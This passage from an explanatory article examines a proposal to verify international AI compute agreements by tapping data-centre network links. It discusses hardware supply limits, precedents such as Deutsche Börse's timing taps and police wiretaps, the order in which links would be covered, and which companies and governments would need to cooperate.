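| 15 million H100-equivalents | 58,600 | 1.2 years | 9.4 years |
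| 20 million chips, July 2026 | 78,100 | 1.6 years | 12.5 years |
| 100 million H100-equivalents | 390,600 | 7.8 years | 62.5 years |

These forecasts may not be a good guide to the switches that taps need. Another firm, Cignal AI, expects the market to exceed $2.5 billion in 2029, or about $50,000 per switch if 50,000 are sold. Cankaya's tap needs a simpler device with a single output, at a quarter of that price. Manufacturers might be able to make many more of those, and Cankaya thinks low demand now limits production more than manufacturing difficulty does.

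Transceivers are the other bottleneck. If all 78,000 pods had multimode links in both networks, replacing one level of links in each network would take about 25 million twin modules. These are 800G-class modules, which AI companies already compete for, and a November 2025 forecast put 2026 production at about 49 million. The actual need would be smaller because many clusters already use single-mode fibre.

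Splitters and FPGAs should be easier to find. At eight splitters per DR4 link, 78,000 pods would need about 200 million splitters. Cankaya cites roughly the same number for a single phone company, China Mobile, over 2025 to 2027. The pods would also need 310,000 to 550,000 FPGAs, and Cankaya guesses from revenue figures that manufacturers make a few million suitable ones a year.

Rapid growth makes the problem larger but also reduces the share of capacity that would need retrofitting. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, about 60% of the computing power in use at the end of 2027 will have been installed that year. A rule that required single-mode links and built-in splitters in every new cluster would therefore cover most of the world's capacity within about a year, with no retrofitting. Older clusters would still be large enough for a secret run, so they would need taps too.

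### Stock exchanges, wiretaps and secret networks

Cankaya's main precedent is Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, which has to know which order arrived first. The exchange's present system went live in summer 2017, according to A-Team Insight. Arista, which now sells the equipment, says the exchange installed 60 devices over six months. Each contains an FPGA and a large buffer, so it can record bursts of traffic without losing packets.

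Lohr and Neusüß (2019), two of the exchange's staff, report in their talk *Understanding an ultra-fast market through ultra-accurate time synchronization* that passive taps copy more than 260 order lines to over 500 recording ports. Their clocks have to agree to within a few nanoseconds because the fastest traders react in about 39 nanoseconds, after subtracting the network's delay. At that precision, even the length of the cable between a tap and its clock matters.

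If all 500 ports run at 10 Gbps, the system can record 5 Tbps. That is about eight times the 600 Gbps of customer traffic expected from Colossus 1, so tapping external links would not require a much larger system. But it is only a fortieth of the capacity of the links between one 256-GPU pod and its neighbours.

Deutsche Börse's taps only partly support Cankaya's claim that capture "by mutually distrustful parties" already exists. Traders may want to hide what they do, but they don't own the building or the taps. Deutsche Börse chose the supplier, installed the devices and can read everything they record. It did not have to convince a hostile state that the equipment was trustworthy, or use equipment built by that state to prove its own honesty.

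Police wiretaps are also an imperfect precedent. Many countries require phone companies to provide equipment that copies a suspect's calls under a warrant, but the suspect has no control over that equipment, whereas the prover in an AI audit runs the building where the taps sit. The Infodas network card described earlier shows that allied governments can approve an FPGA for secret traffic, but those governments share an enemy and an approval process, which the parties to an AI audit may not.

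Commercial taps usually store the traffic itself. Cankaya lists LDA's NeoTap X, which records 100 Gbps and has 60 TB of storage, enough for 80 minutes at full speed. Audit taps could reuse the receivers and buffers from such products, but they would need new equipment for hashing and for the checks between rivals.

### Which links first?

Cankaya proposes starting with external links, where a dollar buys the most security. Storage taps would follow, over a few months if the matter were urgent or about a year otherwise. Taps between pods would come last, over several years, while manufacturers increased the supply of switches and transceivers. Cankaya thinks urgency could shorten this stage too.

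This order works better for monitoring chatbots than for monitoring training. During the first two stages, the verifier would have no record of the gradients. A run like Meta's takes little more than two months, so a prover could complete several before the last taps arrived. Storage taps would narrow this gap in the record, unless the prover kept its checkpoints and training data inside the servers. At sites that only answer customers' queries, a cap on traffic could be a temporary measure.

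The verifier could also give the scarce switches to the largest training clusters first. At eight per pod, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs needs 512 switches. The 10,000 made in 2023 would have been enough for 320,000 GPUs, more than Colossus 1 contains. The prover would then have to run a secret job on smaller clusters, or spread it over several sites and send gradients across external links that already have taps.

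A plan based on pods and ordinary fibres would miss a lot of new hardware. The two-way fibres inside TPU pods may need a new kind of tap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. By the estimate above, that is more than a quarter of the capacity added in those three months.

### Who would have to agree?

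Relatively few owners and governments would have to cooperate. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so an agreement between those two countries could cover about four-fifths of that capacity.

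The technology is not ready for such an agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have inspected. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, which seems realistic only for the external links.

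Waiting for a treaty before starting the engineering would use up much of that time. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options late in the Cold War and eventually made possible agreements such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Working taps might likewise make governments more willing to discuss limits they now consider impossible to check.

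Cankaya recommends a small pilot on a cluster that only answers prompts, built from parts already on sale. The pilot could also replace some of the guesses in the cost estimate. Cankaya had no data on the mix of traffic that crosses the edge of a real AI data centre, so the estimate for external links includes a hundredfold allowance. An operator could measure that mix with its existing network equipment before installing any taps.
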